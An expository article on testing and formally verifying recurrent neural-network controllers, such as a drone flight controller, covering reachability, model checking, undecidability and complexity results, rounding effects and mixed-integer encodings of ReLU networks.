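# Testing and Verifying Learned Controllers Whose Internal State Cannot Be Enumerated

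## Controllers with memory, and why their states cannot be listed

A controller is the part of a machine that receives observations and chooses actions. In a drone, it takes in position, tilt and speed many times a second and sets the power of each motor. Engineers have long built controllers from hand-written equations, and they now also train neural networks to do this. Training adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called the network's weights, until the machine behaves well. Verification means trying to prove that the machine can never do a specified harmful thing, such as hitting a wall, while testing means searching for a case in which it does. Both are harder when the controller has a memory, because its next action depends on its whole past, and even a small memory can have more possible states than any computer could check one by one.

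### What a memory adds

The simplest trained controller has no memory. It is a fixed function from the current observation to an action. Engineers call the network inside it feed-forward because numbers pass through its layers in one direction and none are stored. Since the same observation always gives the same action, a proof about the network only has to cover the possible observations and can ignore whatever came before them.

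A single observation often omits information the controller needs. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained one network to fly many different quadrotors (drones with four propellers) without any information about the drone's weight, the strength of its motors or how fast they are turning. Without memory, a network in this position has to fly cautiously. When the drone is in danger, the network must pick the action that would save the least agile drone it might be flying, even if the actual drone could safely continue. A network with memory can infer which drone it is flying from earlier observations. For example, if a motor command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1 and a command of 2 produces an acceleration of 4, the network needs both results to infer how thrust grows with the command. *RAPTOR* also argues formally that, because the controller cannot observe the full state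 or the drone's physical constants, the best action depends on all earlier observations and actions, and no smaller set of observable quantities can replace that history. The network has only 2,084 parameters and a memory of 16 numbers, and it flew ten real quadrotors weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms.

A network of this kind is recurrent: it passes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. Write x_t for the observation at step t, h_t for the hidden state and u_t for the action. Then

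h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)

u_t = g(h_t)

where training has fixed both f and g. In the plainest design, f multiplies the old hidden state by one table of weights and the new observation by another, adds the results and a constant, and applies the function max(0, x), known as the ReLU, to each number. The drone controller uses a more elaborate update, the gated recurrent unit, which also computes how much of the old memory to keep. The pattern is the same. Since u_t depends on h_t, and h_t on h_{t-1}, the same observation can lead to different actions on different occasions.

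Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has one memory cell, s, which starts at zero, and the output at each step is simply the content of the cell:

s_t = max(0, s_{t-1} + x_t), with s_0 = 0

The inputs may be any real numbers between −3 and 3. For the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 the calculation runs as follows.

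| Step | Input | Cell before | Sum | Cell after (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

At the third step an input of −1 gives an output of 1, but the same input at the first step would have given 0. The fourth step returns the cell to zero, and from then on the network behaves exactly as if it had just been switched on. Any two input histories that end in the same hidden state have the same effect on the network's later behavior. Verification methods for recurrent networks therefore concentrate on the hidden state, which holds everything about the past that can still affect the network's output.

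### The closed loop and its bad states

A controller steers a plant, meaning the machine under control and its surroundings, and each action changes what the controller observes next. Together, the controller and plant form a closed loop. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes the plant by an equation of the form x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the plant's state, which the controller observes in full, and u_t is the controller's action. The paper then approximates the plant with a second recurrent network and joins it to the controller to form one larger network whose output at each step is its next input. In general, the state of a closed loop consists of the plant's state and the controller's hidden state. Two drones with the same position, speed and tilt may fly off differently because their controllers'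 hidden states differ.

The loop also affects how many steps a check must cover. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls the loops in recurrent networks very simple because the number of repetitions is just the length of the input, so a sentence of twelve words takes twelve passes. That is fair for text, but a controller keeps running until someone switches it off. Whoever checks it must either choose a horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers, or find an argument that covers every step. Eschmann and colleagues trained their network on sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds of flight, then flew many times until the battery was empty without noticing any limit. They conclude that it probably copes with flights of any length. This is good evidence about ordinary flights but weaker evidence about unusual ones, because unusual conditions can affect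 the controller through its memory. On some drones the height oscillated slowly, and the researchers could reproduce the effect in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They attribute it to the network's reliance on changes in velocity to work out the effect of its own earlier actions.

Albarghouthi considers full correctness an unrealistic goal for neural networks, since nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. A safety property requires less, only that the system never enter a specified set of bad states. His examples include a factory robot that must stay below a speed limit and keep out of dangerous parts of the plant. Liveness properties, by contrast, require that something good eventually happens. Checking only safety properties leaves out relatively little for controllers, because many of the worst outcomes, such as a collision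 or a fall, are easy to express as conditions on positions and speeds.

For the one-cell network, Jacoby and colleagues define any output of 16 or more as bad and set the horizon at five steps. They phrase the problem as a search for a violation, meaning five inputs between −3 and 3 that bring the output to at least 16. A solver receives the limits on the inputs, the network, the bad outputs and the number of steps, and either finds inputs that satisfy all the conditions, which are then a counterexample, or shows that none exist. The run in the table peaked at 2, but one run cannot rule out a violation on other inputs. Restricting the inputs to whole numbers leaves 7^5 = 16,807 sequences, few enough to try them all, but even if none reached 16, the fractions in between would still need a separate argument.

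Such an argument usually deals with sets of states. The reachable set at step t contains every state the system can be in at that step, from any allowed start and under any allowed inputs. After one step, the cell of the toy network can hold any value from 0 to 3, so that interval is its reachable set. If the reachable sets up to the horizon contain no bad state, the system is safe for that long. Zhang and Xu also compute backward reachable sets, which contain all the starting states from which the system arrives in a given target at step t. If the target is the set of bad states, these are the starting states to avoid.

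Exact reachable sets soon become complicated, so many methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the true one and possibly more. Suppose a method computes that the cell lies between −1 and 4 after the first step. If the bad outputs began at 10, this loose interval would prove safety just as well as the exact one. If they began at 3.5, the interval would overlap them, and the method might report a spurious counterexample, such as a failure at 3.8 that no input can produce. A loose set can cause false alarms like this, but it cannot wrongly prove safety, because it contains every real behaviour.

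A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "cannot tell" to every question would be sound. Albarghouthi's textbook divides methods by whether they are complete. Constraint-based methods translate the network exactly into a system of equations and inequalities and are complete, while abstraction-based methods propagate over-approximated sets through the network and may end without an answer. A complete method may still take too long to be useful to an engineer.

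### Visiting every state

A classic way to verify a system with finitely many states, both soundly and completely, is to check all of them. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis with Jean-Pierre Queille in France, developed this idea in the early 1980s as model checking. In its simplest form, the program keeps a table of states. It enters the starting states, then every state the system can reach from those in one step, and repeats this for the new entries until it finds no more. The table then holds every reachable state. If one of them is bad, the program can trace the path back to the start and print it as a counterexample. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, says that the importance of this feature is impossible to overestimate, and some engineers use model checkers only to find counterexamples.

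The work grows in proportion to the number of states, and that number can grow exponentially with the size of the system. A counter with n bits has 2^n states, and n components running side by side, each with m states, can have m^n states in combination. This is the state-explosion problem, which Clarke calls the major problem of the field. The early program that he and his colleagues published in 1983 checked a communication protocol with 20 states. In the lecture, Emerson says that plain enumeration can comfortably handle about a million states. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) puts the limit of the enumeration methods then published at 10^8.

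The drone controller is far outside that range. Suppose its computer stores each of the 16 hidden numbers in 32 bits, a common format. The hidden state then takes up 16 × 32 = 512 bits, which allows 2^512 combinations, or about 10^154. A single hidden number has 2^32 possible values, roughly four billion, which is more than the 10^8 of 1992. A computer checking a billion billion combinations every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10^36 by now.

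Many of these combinations never occur. The numbers in a standard gated recurrent unit stay between −1 and 1 if they start there, and only about half of all 32-bit values lie in that range. That saves one bit per number and brings the total down to about 10^149. The feasible hidden states, those that some real history of observations and actions can produce, may be far fewer still. But nobody has a list of them, and there are too many histories to make one by trying them all, because each observation of the drone controller consists of 22 numbers and a new one arrives at every step. The state of the plant adds still more combinations.

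### How hardware and software escaped

A large number of states does not by itself rule out model checking. *Symbolic model checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1990) presented a method that handled systems with more than 10^20 states. Three of the drone's hidden numbers already have more possible combinations than that. The program describes a set of states by a logical formula over their bits, without listing them, and stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. For example, the formula "a and b, or c and d" picks out seven of the sixteen combinations of four bits. If the state has a hundred more bits that the formula does not mention, the same graph describes seven times 2^100 states. The program computes the successors of the entire set in one operation and repeats this until the set stops growing. Later refinements handled more than 10^120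 states.

Abstraction goes further by discarding information. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) groups the values of a variable into a few classes, for instance by their remainder after division by some integer, and builds a smaller system that allows every move the original allows, and perhaps others. Any property that holds on all paths of the smaller system therefore holds on all paths of the original. The paper uses this method to verify an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10^1300 reachable states. That is far more than 10^154, so the number of states cannot be the real obstacle for recurrent networks. A property that fails in the smaller system may still hold in the original, so modern tools replay each counterexample on the original system and, if it is spurious, use it to refine the classes and try again.

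Bounded model checking looks for failures only within a fixed number of steps, k. It writes a logical formula for "the system starts in an allowed state, makes k legal moves and is in a bad state at some point", and a solver looks for true and false values that satisfy it. The lecture reports that a solver took 69 seconds to find a failure 37 steps from the start in a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements. If no values satisfy the formula, the system is safe for k steps, but a longer failure may still exist.

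### What is different about a trained state

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) suggests viewing a recurrent network as an automaton with infinitely many states, one for each vector of real numbers its memory could hold. On a chip the number of states is finite, but mathematicians generally reason about the idealised network. The symbolic search of Burch and colleagues always ends when there are finitely many states, because the set of states it has found cannot keep growing. Over the real numbers, the search may never end. For example, the value in the toy network's cell can increase forever if positive inputs keep coming, so the set of values it might hold keeps growing. For some questions about recurrent networks, no general algorithm can exist.

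The loss of structure is probably the greater difficulty in practice. Burch and colleagues attribute their success to regularity, because a system with many components tends to repeat itself and a good representation can exploit the repetition. Designers build that regularity in, but training doesn't guarantee it in a table of weights. Decision diagrams also handle some arithmetic badly. The diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers grows exponentially with n however one arranges it, and a gated recurrent unit multiplies computed numbers at every step.

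Abstraction is difficult for a related reason. An engineer who replaces a register by its remainder knows what the register is for, but nobody assigned a purpose to each of the drone controller's 16 hidden numbers. These numbers do contain meaningful information. Eschmann and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from them, accounting for about 95% of its variation on held-out flights. The formula can't support a proof, however, because it blends the hidden numbers and is right on average, while an abstraction has to account for every transition. Dividing the space of hidden states into a regular grid doesn't require knowing what the numbers mean, but ten slices for each of 16 numbers already make 10^16 boxes.

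Real numbers have one advantage over bits, which is their geometry. A ReLU network is piecewise linear. The toy network outputs the sum where the sum is positive and zero elsewhere, and these two rules cover infinitely many states. A method can therefore move a whole interval or polygon of hidden states through the network at once, as the symbolic methods did with sets of bit patterns. Bounded checking also works here, with one copy of the network for each step.

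The number of cases then explodes again, because an exact method has to consider two cases for every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input might be either negative or positive within the range under study. A plain ReLU network with 16 hidden numbers, running at the drone's rate of 100 steps per second, passes through 800 ReLUs in half a second. If all of them were unstable, there would be 2^800 combinations of cases, more than the number of states that were already too many to list. Most combinations contain cases that contradict one another or the limits on the inputs, and a solver can often discard these in bulk. To handle the rest, Zhang and Xu limit how many unstable ReLUs they treat exactly. They rank the ReLUs by how much precision would be lost by over-approximating each one, treat the most important exactly, and over-approximate the others.

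## What theory says can and cannot be decided

The most basic safety question about a recurrent network is whether it can ever reach a bad state. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every network. The proof assumes that each number in the network's hidden state is an exact real number, which can store unlimited data, and uses that storage to make the network work as a general-purpose computer. If the number of steps or the precision of the numbers is limited, the question can be answered in principle, though often not in a reasonable time.

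### An unlimited memory in one number

If a network stores a string of zeros and ones as the binary digits of a single hidden number between 0 and 1, two problems arise. First, two different strings can become the same number, because in binary 0.0111… with ones forever equals 0.1, just as 0.0999… equals 0.1 in decimal. Second, the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at one half, and a ReLU network cannot reproduce that jump because it computes only continuous functions.

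Both problems disappear in base 4 if the digit 1 stands for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. The word 01 then becomes the digits 1 and 3, or 1/4 + 3/16 = 0.4375. Every code that starts with a 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and every code that starts with a 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. Since no code falls in the gap, a continuous function can climb across it and still give the right digit wherever it matters:

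lead(x) = 1 + 8·max(0, x − 1/2) − 8·max(0, x − 3/4)

For 0.4375, lead(0.4375) = 1. To remove that digit, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit, giving 4 × 0.4375 − 1 = 0.75, the code for the remaining word, 1. Then lead(0.75) = 3, and removing that digit leaves 0. To put a symbol in front, the network adds its digit and divides by 4, so (0.75 + 1)/4 brings back 0.4375. The number works as a stack, in which the last symbol added is the first to come off, and with exact arithmetic it can hold any number of symbols.

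Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. One stack holds the tape to the left of the head, and the other holds the rest. When the head moves right, a symbol moves from the second stack to the first. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced this kind of encoding in 1991 and proved that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Their networks used a ramp function that levels off at 0 and 1 instead of the ReLU.

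Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, found that a very narrow network suffices. For any Turing machine, they construct a ReLU network in which no layer has more than four units. It turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, and these become its next input:

x_{k+1} = N(x_k)

The first number holds the left part of the tape, and the second holds the machine's internal state followed by the right part. The third is scratch space. The network receives no input after the start, but a closed loop also has this form once N includes the plant, as when Zhang and Xu join their controller to a network that approximates the plant.

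### Starting points that encode nothing

The simulation works if the starting numbers are valid codes. But a safety check usually covers a whole region of starting points, such as every position within a metre of the launch pad. Such regions are typically convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Almost every number in an interval has a 0 or a 2 among its base-4 digits and so encodes no tape. From such a point, the simulator might enter the bad region for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine, and answering the safety question would then no longer answer the question about the machine.

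The network cannot first convert every starting point into a valid code. Valid codes are separated by gaps at every scale, so a continuous function that maps a convex region into them must send the whole region to a single code. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number as a flag that starts at 0. Before each simulated step, the network computes an error that is 0 if the leading digits and the internal state are both valid, and positive otherwise. It then sets the flag to the larger of its old value and this error. The flag therefore never decreases, and the target region contains only points whose flag is still 0.

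For example, a starting value of 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its leading digit is 0, so the error is 1/2, and the flag jumps to 1/2 at the first step and never drops below it. A value of 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4 and passes every check. The network checks only the digits that the head reaches, one step at a time, which is enough because a digit that the machine never reads cannot affect what it does. With the flag, the network can reach the target from some point in an ordinary box of starting points exactly when the Turing machine accepts some tape.

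### What a time limit buys

Reachability is the problem of deciding whether at least one starting point in a given region leads the network into a given target. If the target is the set of bad states, a yes answer means the system is unsafe.

Reachability is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it eventually stops, and a general method for reachability would do that. Reachability is undecidable even for one fixed network of width four, where only the starting point varies, because the network can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine as a program.

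The impossibility mainly affects attempts to confirm that a system is safe. A program that tries more and more starting points for longer and longer runs will eventually find a failure if one exists. On a safe system the search never ends, and no other method can always confirm that the system is safe. Bournez and colleagues prove that even estimating the most extreme output the network can ever produce, to within any fixed error below 1/4, is undecidable.

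Setting a horizon makes the problem decidable, but its difficulty then depends on whether the horizon is written in unary or binary. The number 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary but only ten digits in binary. Theorists measure a method's running time against the length of its input, so a unary horizon allows the method time in proportion to the number of steps. With a binary horizon, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the input. An hour of flight at 100 steps per second is 360,000 steps, which takes 19 binary digits to write, and ten more digits make the flight about a thousand times longer.

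For a unary horizon, reachability is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. For reachability, the evidence is a starting point, and a computer checks it by running the network. If any starting point reaches the target, then one whose coordinates are reasonably short fractions does too. This is because the whole run is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed at every step. The starting region, these signs and the target then form a system of linear inequalities, and any such system that has a solution has one made of reasonably short fractions.

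Safety is harder to demonstrate than failure. Anyone can replay a single failing run, but no known form of evidence for safety is always short and quick to check. Measuring what share of the inputs leads to failure is harder still. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this by relating the problem to counting the solutions of a logical formula.

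When the horizon is written in binary, the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that the evidence and the time to check it may be exponentially long. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Many researchers used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, in *Computational Complexity*). Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n measures the size of the formula. This grows more slowly than any exponential but much faster than any polynomial. It would therefore be wrong to claim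 that checking a network over a fixed horizon must take exponential time, although the known methods can still take impractically long.

All these results concern the ReLU. Gated recurrent units like the one in the drone controller use smooth curves, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which involve the exponential function. Bollig sets out a language for stating exact properties of networks that include these curves, and proves that the language is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with the exponential function is. Alfred Tarski asked whether that theory is decidable, and the question is still open. Allowing a tolerance avoids the difficulty. A method then has to answer yes if some run comes within a distance δ of the target and no if every run stays more than 2δ away, and may answer either way in between. Bournez and colleagues show that for a unary horizon this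 version is NP-complete for all the common smooth curves, at width six.

### Networks that receive an input at every step

A controller receives a new observation at every step, so a search for failures must consider sequences of observations as well as starting points. The simplest design of this kind is a network with one ReLU layer as its memory that reads symbols from a finite alphabet. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some sequence of symbols brings its final score to one half. For the proof, Bollig constructs networks that simulate a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves at random between a few states with odds that depend on the symbol it reads. The network's hidden values store the probability of each state. It was already known to be undecidable whether some sequence of symbols gives such an automaton at least a one-half chance of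 ending in a chosen state.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, studied a newer family of recurrent networks, which developers use mainly for language. In a state space model, each layer updates its memory by a linear rule,

h_t = A(x_t)·h_{t-1} + B(x_t)

and an ordinary feed-forward network then computes the layer's output from h_t and x_t. In the time-invariant class, the matrix A is always the same. In the diagonal class, A may depend on the input but only rescales each hidden number separately. The problem is to decide whether the model accepts any input sequence at all. It covers many safety questions, since "accept" can stand for any behaviour that an engineer wants to rule out.

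The problem is undecidable for both classes, but the proof stores its unlimited data differently. It uses a Minsky machine, which has two counters and can only add one, subtract one or test whether a counter is zero, yet can compute anything a Turing machine can. The model checks whether its input sequence is a valid record of such a machine's run. Its first layer keeps the two counts by addition, much as the one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues adds each input to its cell. The second layer uses the rule h_t = h_{t-1}/4 + x_t, which shifts the earlier entries two binary places to the right, to recover the preceding entry and test whether the step from it to the current one was legal. The third layer adds up the violations. The model accepts if there are no violations and the last entry is the machine's final state. It therefore accepts some sequence exactly when the Minsky machine has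 a run that reaches its final state.

Counting needs little precision. After a million steps a counter is at most one million, which fits in 20 bits. So the problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length, as Alsmann and Lange show. It becomes decidable if the number of bits is fixed in advance or the sequence has a maximum length.

| Limit | ReLU network of width 4, no inputs | Diagonal state space model | Time-invariant state space model |
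|---|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Number of steps, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Number of steps, in binary | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | NP-hard, in NEXP |
| Constant number of bits, any number of steps | not covered | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The problem for diagonal models is among the hardest in PSPACE because these models can multiply an old memory by a factor that depends on the current input. The proof uses such a factor to track conditions like "A has held ever since B last occurred". A gated recurrent unit also multiplies its old memory by computed factors, so in this respect it resembles the diagonal models more than the time-invariant ones.

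### What finite precision changes

No physical controller can store an endless string. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and each symbol in the base-4 code takes two, so one hidden number can hold about twelve symbols. Rounding also ruins the simulation, because every move of the head multiplies a stored number, and any error in it, by 4. An error of one part in a billion exceeds 1 after fifteen moves.

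A network with n hidden numbers of b bits each has at most 2^(bn) hidden states, so it is decidable whether an input sequence of any length can lead to a failure. If a run that ends in failure passes through the same hidden state twice, the inputs between the two visits can be cut without changing the rest of the run. The shortest failure therefore never repeats a state and takes fewer than 2^(bn) steps. Alsmann and Lange make the same argument for state space models with several layers. In a closed loop, the plant's state must also repeat before inputs can be cut, so the bound has to include its bits too.

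For the drone controller, the bound is 2^512 steps, which would take more than 10^144 years of flight at 100 steps per second. Fixed precision therefore makes the horizon finite, but still far too long to simulate.

The fixed-precision problem lies in PSPACE because solving it takes relatively little memory. A program can guess the inputs one at a time and keep only the current hidden state and a count of the steps so far. For the drone controller, these take about a thousand bits. Real computers can't guess, but Savitch's theorem shows that replacing the guesses with systematic search at most squares the memory required. The search may still take a very long time, because it may have to go through an enormous number of possibilities.

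The problem stays hard even with less precise numbers. Alsmann and Lange's hardness proof for diagonal models needs only six bits per number, and the difficulty comes from adding more layers and numbers. Engineers often reduce a network's precision to make it run faster on small chips. Going from 32 bits to 8 would shrink the drone controller's bound from 2^512 to 2^128, or about 10^38, which is still far too many states to list.

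### Proofs about exact numbers and machines that round

Many verification tools analyze a network as if it computed with exact numbers, but the installed network rounds after almost every operation. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail in the installed one.

The one-cell network, which adds each input to its cell, shows this. Suppose it runs in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic at 100 steps per second and every input is 1. After about 47 hours, the cell reaches 16,777,216 and stops growing. Just above that value, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so the standard rounding rule rounds 16,777,217 back down to 16,777,216. The cell therefore never reaches 20 million, which it would soon pass in exact arithmetic.

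Rounding can also push a value up. If the cell holds 16,777,218 and the next input is 1, the exact sum is 16,777,219, but the standard rule rounds it up to 16,777,220. If every output above 16,777,219 counts as bad, the real network is unsafe at a step where the exact network is safe.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) cites a 2021 attack on image classifiers by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard as proof that rounding errors can have severe consequences. A complete verifier had declared certain networks robust, meaning that no small change to a given image would alter its classification. Jia and Rinard searched for images where the exact and rounded calculations disagreed, and found small changes that did alter the classification. The verifier missed these changes, despite being complete, because it had checked a slightly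 different network, one that computes without rounding.

One remedy is to model the rounding exactly. Alsmann and colleagues show that for feed-forward networks with a fixed number format and linear conditions on inputs and outputs, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for exact arithmetic. The two versions can still take different amounts of time to solve in practice. With exact arithmetic, once a solver has chosen whether each ReLU is active or inactive, it can use linear programming, a fast method for solving systems of linear inequalities over the real numbers. Rounding breaks each linear piece into a huge number of tiny steps.

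The other remedy is to keep exact arithmetic and leave a safety margin larger than any possible rounding error. For a network with a memory, the size of that margin depends on what each step does to the errors already present. Suppose that rounding adds an error of at most ε per step and that one step can stretch an existing error by a factor of at most L. After k steps the total is at most

ε·(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

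If L is 0.9, the total does not exceed 10ε however long the network runs. If L is 1, as in the one-cell network, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If L is 4, as in the Turing machine simulation, the bound exceeds a billion times ε within 16 steps. A safety margin can cover an unlimited run only in the first case.

### How much the worst case matters

One could object that all these proofs rely on artificial networks, since nobody trains a drone controller to run a universal Turing machine. The constructions need exact weights, and the one by Bournez and colleagues also needs a step that magnifies differences fourfold without error. They acknowledge that their analysis does not explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

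An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and the ones engineers care about may be among them. For example, checking whether a digital circuit can fail within a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, yet the solver that Clarke and his colleagues described found a failure in a large circuit in little more than a minute.

Still, the results show that no program can handle every recurrent network, compute with exact numbers, set no horizon, always finish and always be right, all at once. Every method has to give up at least one of these properties, and it is reasonable to ask a vendor which one. Making the network narrow does not help in general, because width four is already enough for undecidability. Trained networks can also be hard to verify even if they don't encode a Turing machine, because of the number of unstable ReLUs over a long horizon.

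A more promising approach is to restrict how the network's state evolves. Bournez and colleagues suggest networks in which no step increases the distance between two states. Such a network could not magnify fine digits until they become readable, and they believe, but have not proved, that reachability would then be easier than NEXP-complete or undecidable. Their suggestion concerns networks without inputs, and the condition is too weak for controllers. The memory rules in Alsmann and Lange's undecidability proof for state space models also never increase a distance, because they multiply old values only by 0, 1/4 or 1. Multiplying by exactly 1 still allows the model to count, which is enough for undecidability.

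Suppose the drone controller is strictly contracting, so that whenever two copies of it receive the same observation, their hidden states move at least 10% closer together. With 16 numbers between −1 and 1, two hidden states are never more than 8 apart, so after both copies receive the same 64 observations, they are at most 8 × 0.9^64, or less than 0.01, apart. Anything that happened more than 64 steps (0.64 seconds) ago can therefore shift the hidden state by less than 0.01. If the same range of observations is possible at every step, a check of the first 64 steps with a margin of 0.01 covers flights of any length. The margin is essential because the answer to an exact question could still depend on digits of the hidden state too small to matter in practice.

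Ordinary training does not guarantee contraction, and imposing it limits the network's memory. The effect of past inputs on a contracting network fades, so the network cannot retain a single early event for the rest of a flight. That may be acceptable for a drone controller that can keep estimating the strength of its motors from fresh observations. A guarantee about the drone's position would require the whole closed loop, including the drone, to contract, because a gust that moves the drone one metre sideways leaves it there until the controller brings it back.

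Designers could also try to keep the number of unstable ReLUs small. Bournez and colleagues name this number as a better guide to a solver's running time than width or depth. A solver can immediately replace each stable ReLU with a linear formula. If only 20 ReLUs are unstable over the entire horizon, there are at most 2^20, or about a million, combinations of cases. Each combination is a linear problem that the solver can settle in polynomial time, however many stable ReLUs the network contains.

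## Unrolling the controller into a network without loops

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten without its loop. Five steps of the network are the same calculation as five copies in a row, each passing its memory to the next. Building this chain of copies is called unrolling, and the result is an ordinary feed-forward network that takes the whole input sequence at once. Albarghouthi describes a recurrent network as an infinite family of loop-free networks, one for each input length. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out that developers already unroll networks to train them. Unrolling also lets verification tools for feed-forward networks work on recurrent ones.

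### Five copies of the toy network

The question about the one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues was whether inputs between −3 and 3 can bring its output to 16 within five steps. Unrolled, the network consists of five formulas:

s_1 = max(0, x_1)

s_2 = max(0, s_1 + x_2)

s_3 = max(0, s_2 + x_3)

s_4 = max(0, s_3 + x_4)

s_5 = max(0, s_4 + x_5)

Each of the five ReLUs is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero, so there are at most 2^5 = 32 on/off patterns. All 32 can occur here, because a small positive input keeps a ReLU on, and an input of −3 turns it off as long as the cell holds no more than 3.

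Within each pattern, every formula is linear. If all five ReLUs are on, the final output is x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5, which is at most 15. If the third is off and the last two are on, the final output is x_4 + x_5, which is at most 6. In every pattern, the output is the sum of the inputs since the cell was last at zero, so it is at most 3t after t steps. No output can therefore reach 16 within five steps, but the sixth output can reach 18 if all six inputs are 3.

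A person can check 32 patterns by hand, but each additional ReLU can double that number. Verification tools therefore translate the unrolled network into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can often rule out many patterns at once.

### A ReLU as four inequalities

Suppose a ReLU computes y = max(0, z), and its input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The translation introduces a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

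y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·δ

y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then rules out negative inputs. If δ is 0, the third inequality forces y = 0, and y ≥ z rules out positive inputs. So δ records whether the ReLU is on, and the constraints allow exactly the input-output pairs the ReLU can produce. Engineers call this the big-M method, after the large constants that keep an inequality from having any effect when it should not apply. Only an unstable ReLU needs a binary variable. In the toy network, l is −3 for every ReLU, and u is 3 for the first and 15 for the fifth.

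To search for a violation, the solver combines these constraints with the limits on the inputs and a description of the bad outcome. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that it can solve quickly. If this relaxed problem has no solution, there is no violation. If every δ in the solution is 0 or 1, the violation is real and the solution's inputs are the counterexample. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional δ and splits the problem in two, with δ = 0 in one branch and δ = 1 in the other.

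For example, suppose the solver must check whether an input of −1 at the first step of the toy network can give an output of 1. The relaxed problem allows this with δ = 1/3, since the upper limits on the output are then 3 × 1/3 = 1 and −1 + 3 × 2/3 = 1. The solver therefore has to split the problem into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1. With δ = 0 the output must be 0, and with δ = 1 it must equal the input, −1, which contradicts y ≥ 0. An output of 1 is therefore impossible. In a network with 50 unstable ReLUs, a contradiction after fixing one δ would rule out 2^49 patterns. The original question about the toy network needs no splitting, because an output of 16 at the fifth step contradicts the upper limit of 15.

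### Connecting the controller to a plant

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, applied this approach to a controller with memory that steers a plant. They knew of no earlier verification method for such systems. Their controller has one recurrent layer of ReLUs, and its memory starts at zero. The plant has a state, a rule for what the controller observes, which may be only part of that state, and a rule that gives the next state for each action. Linear constraints must describe both rules and the region of starting states, with binary variables where a rule has several linear pieces.

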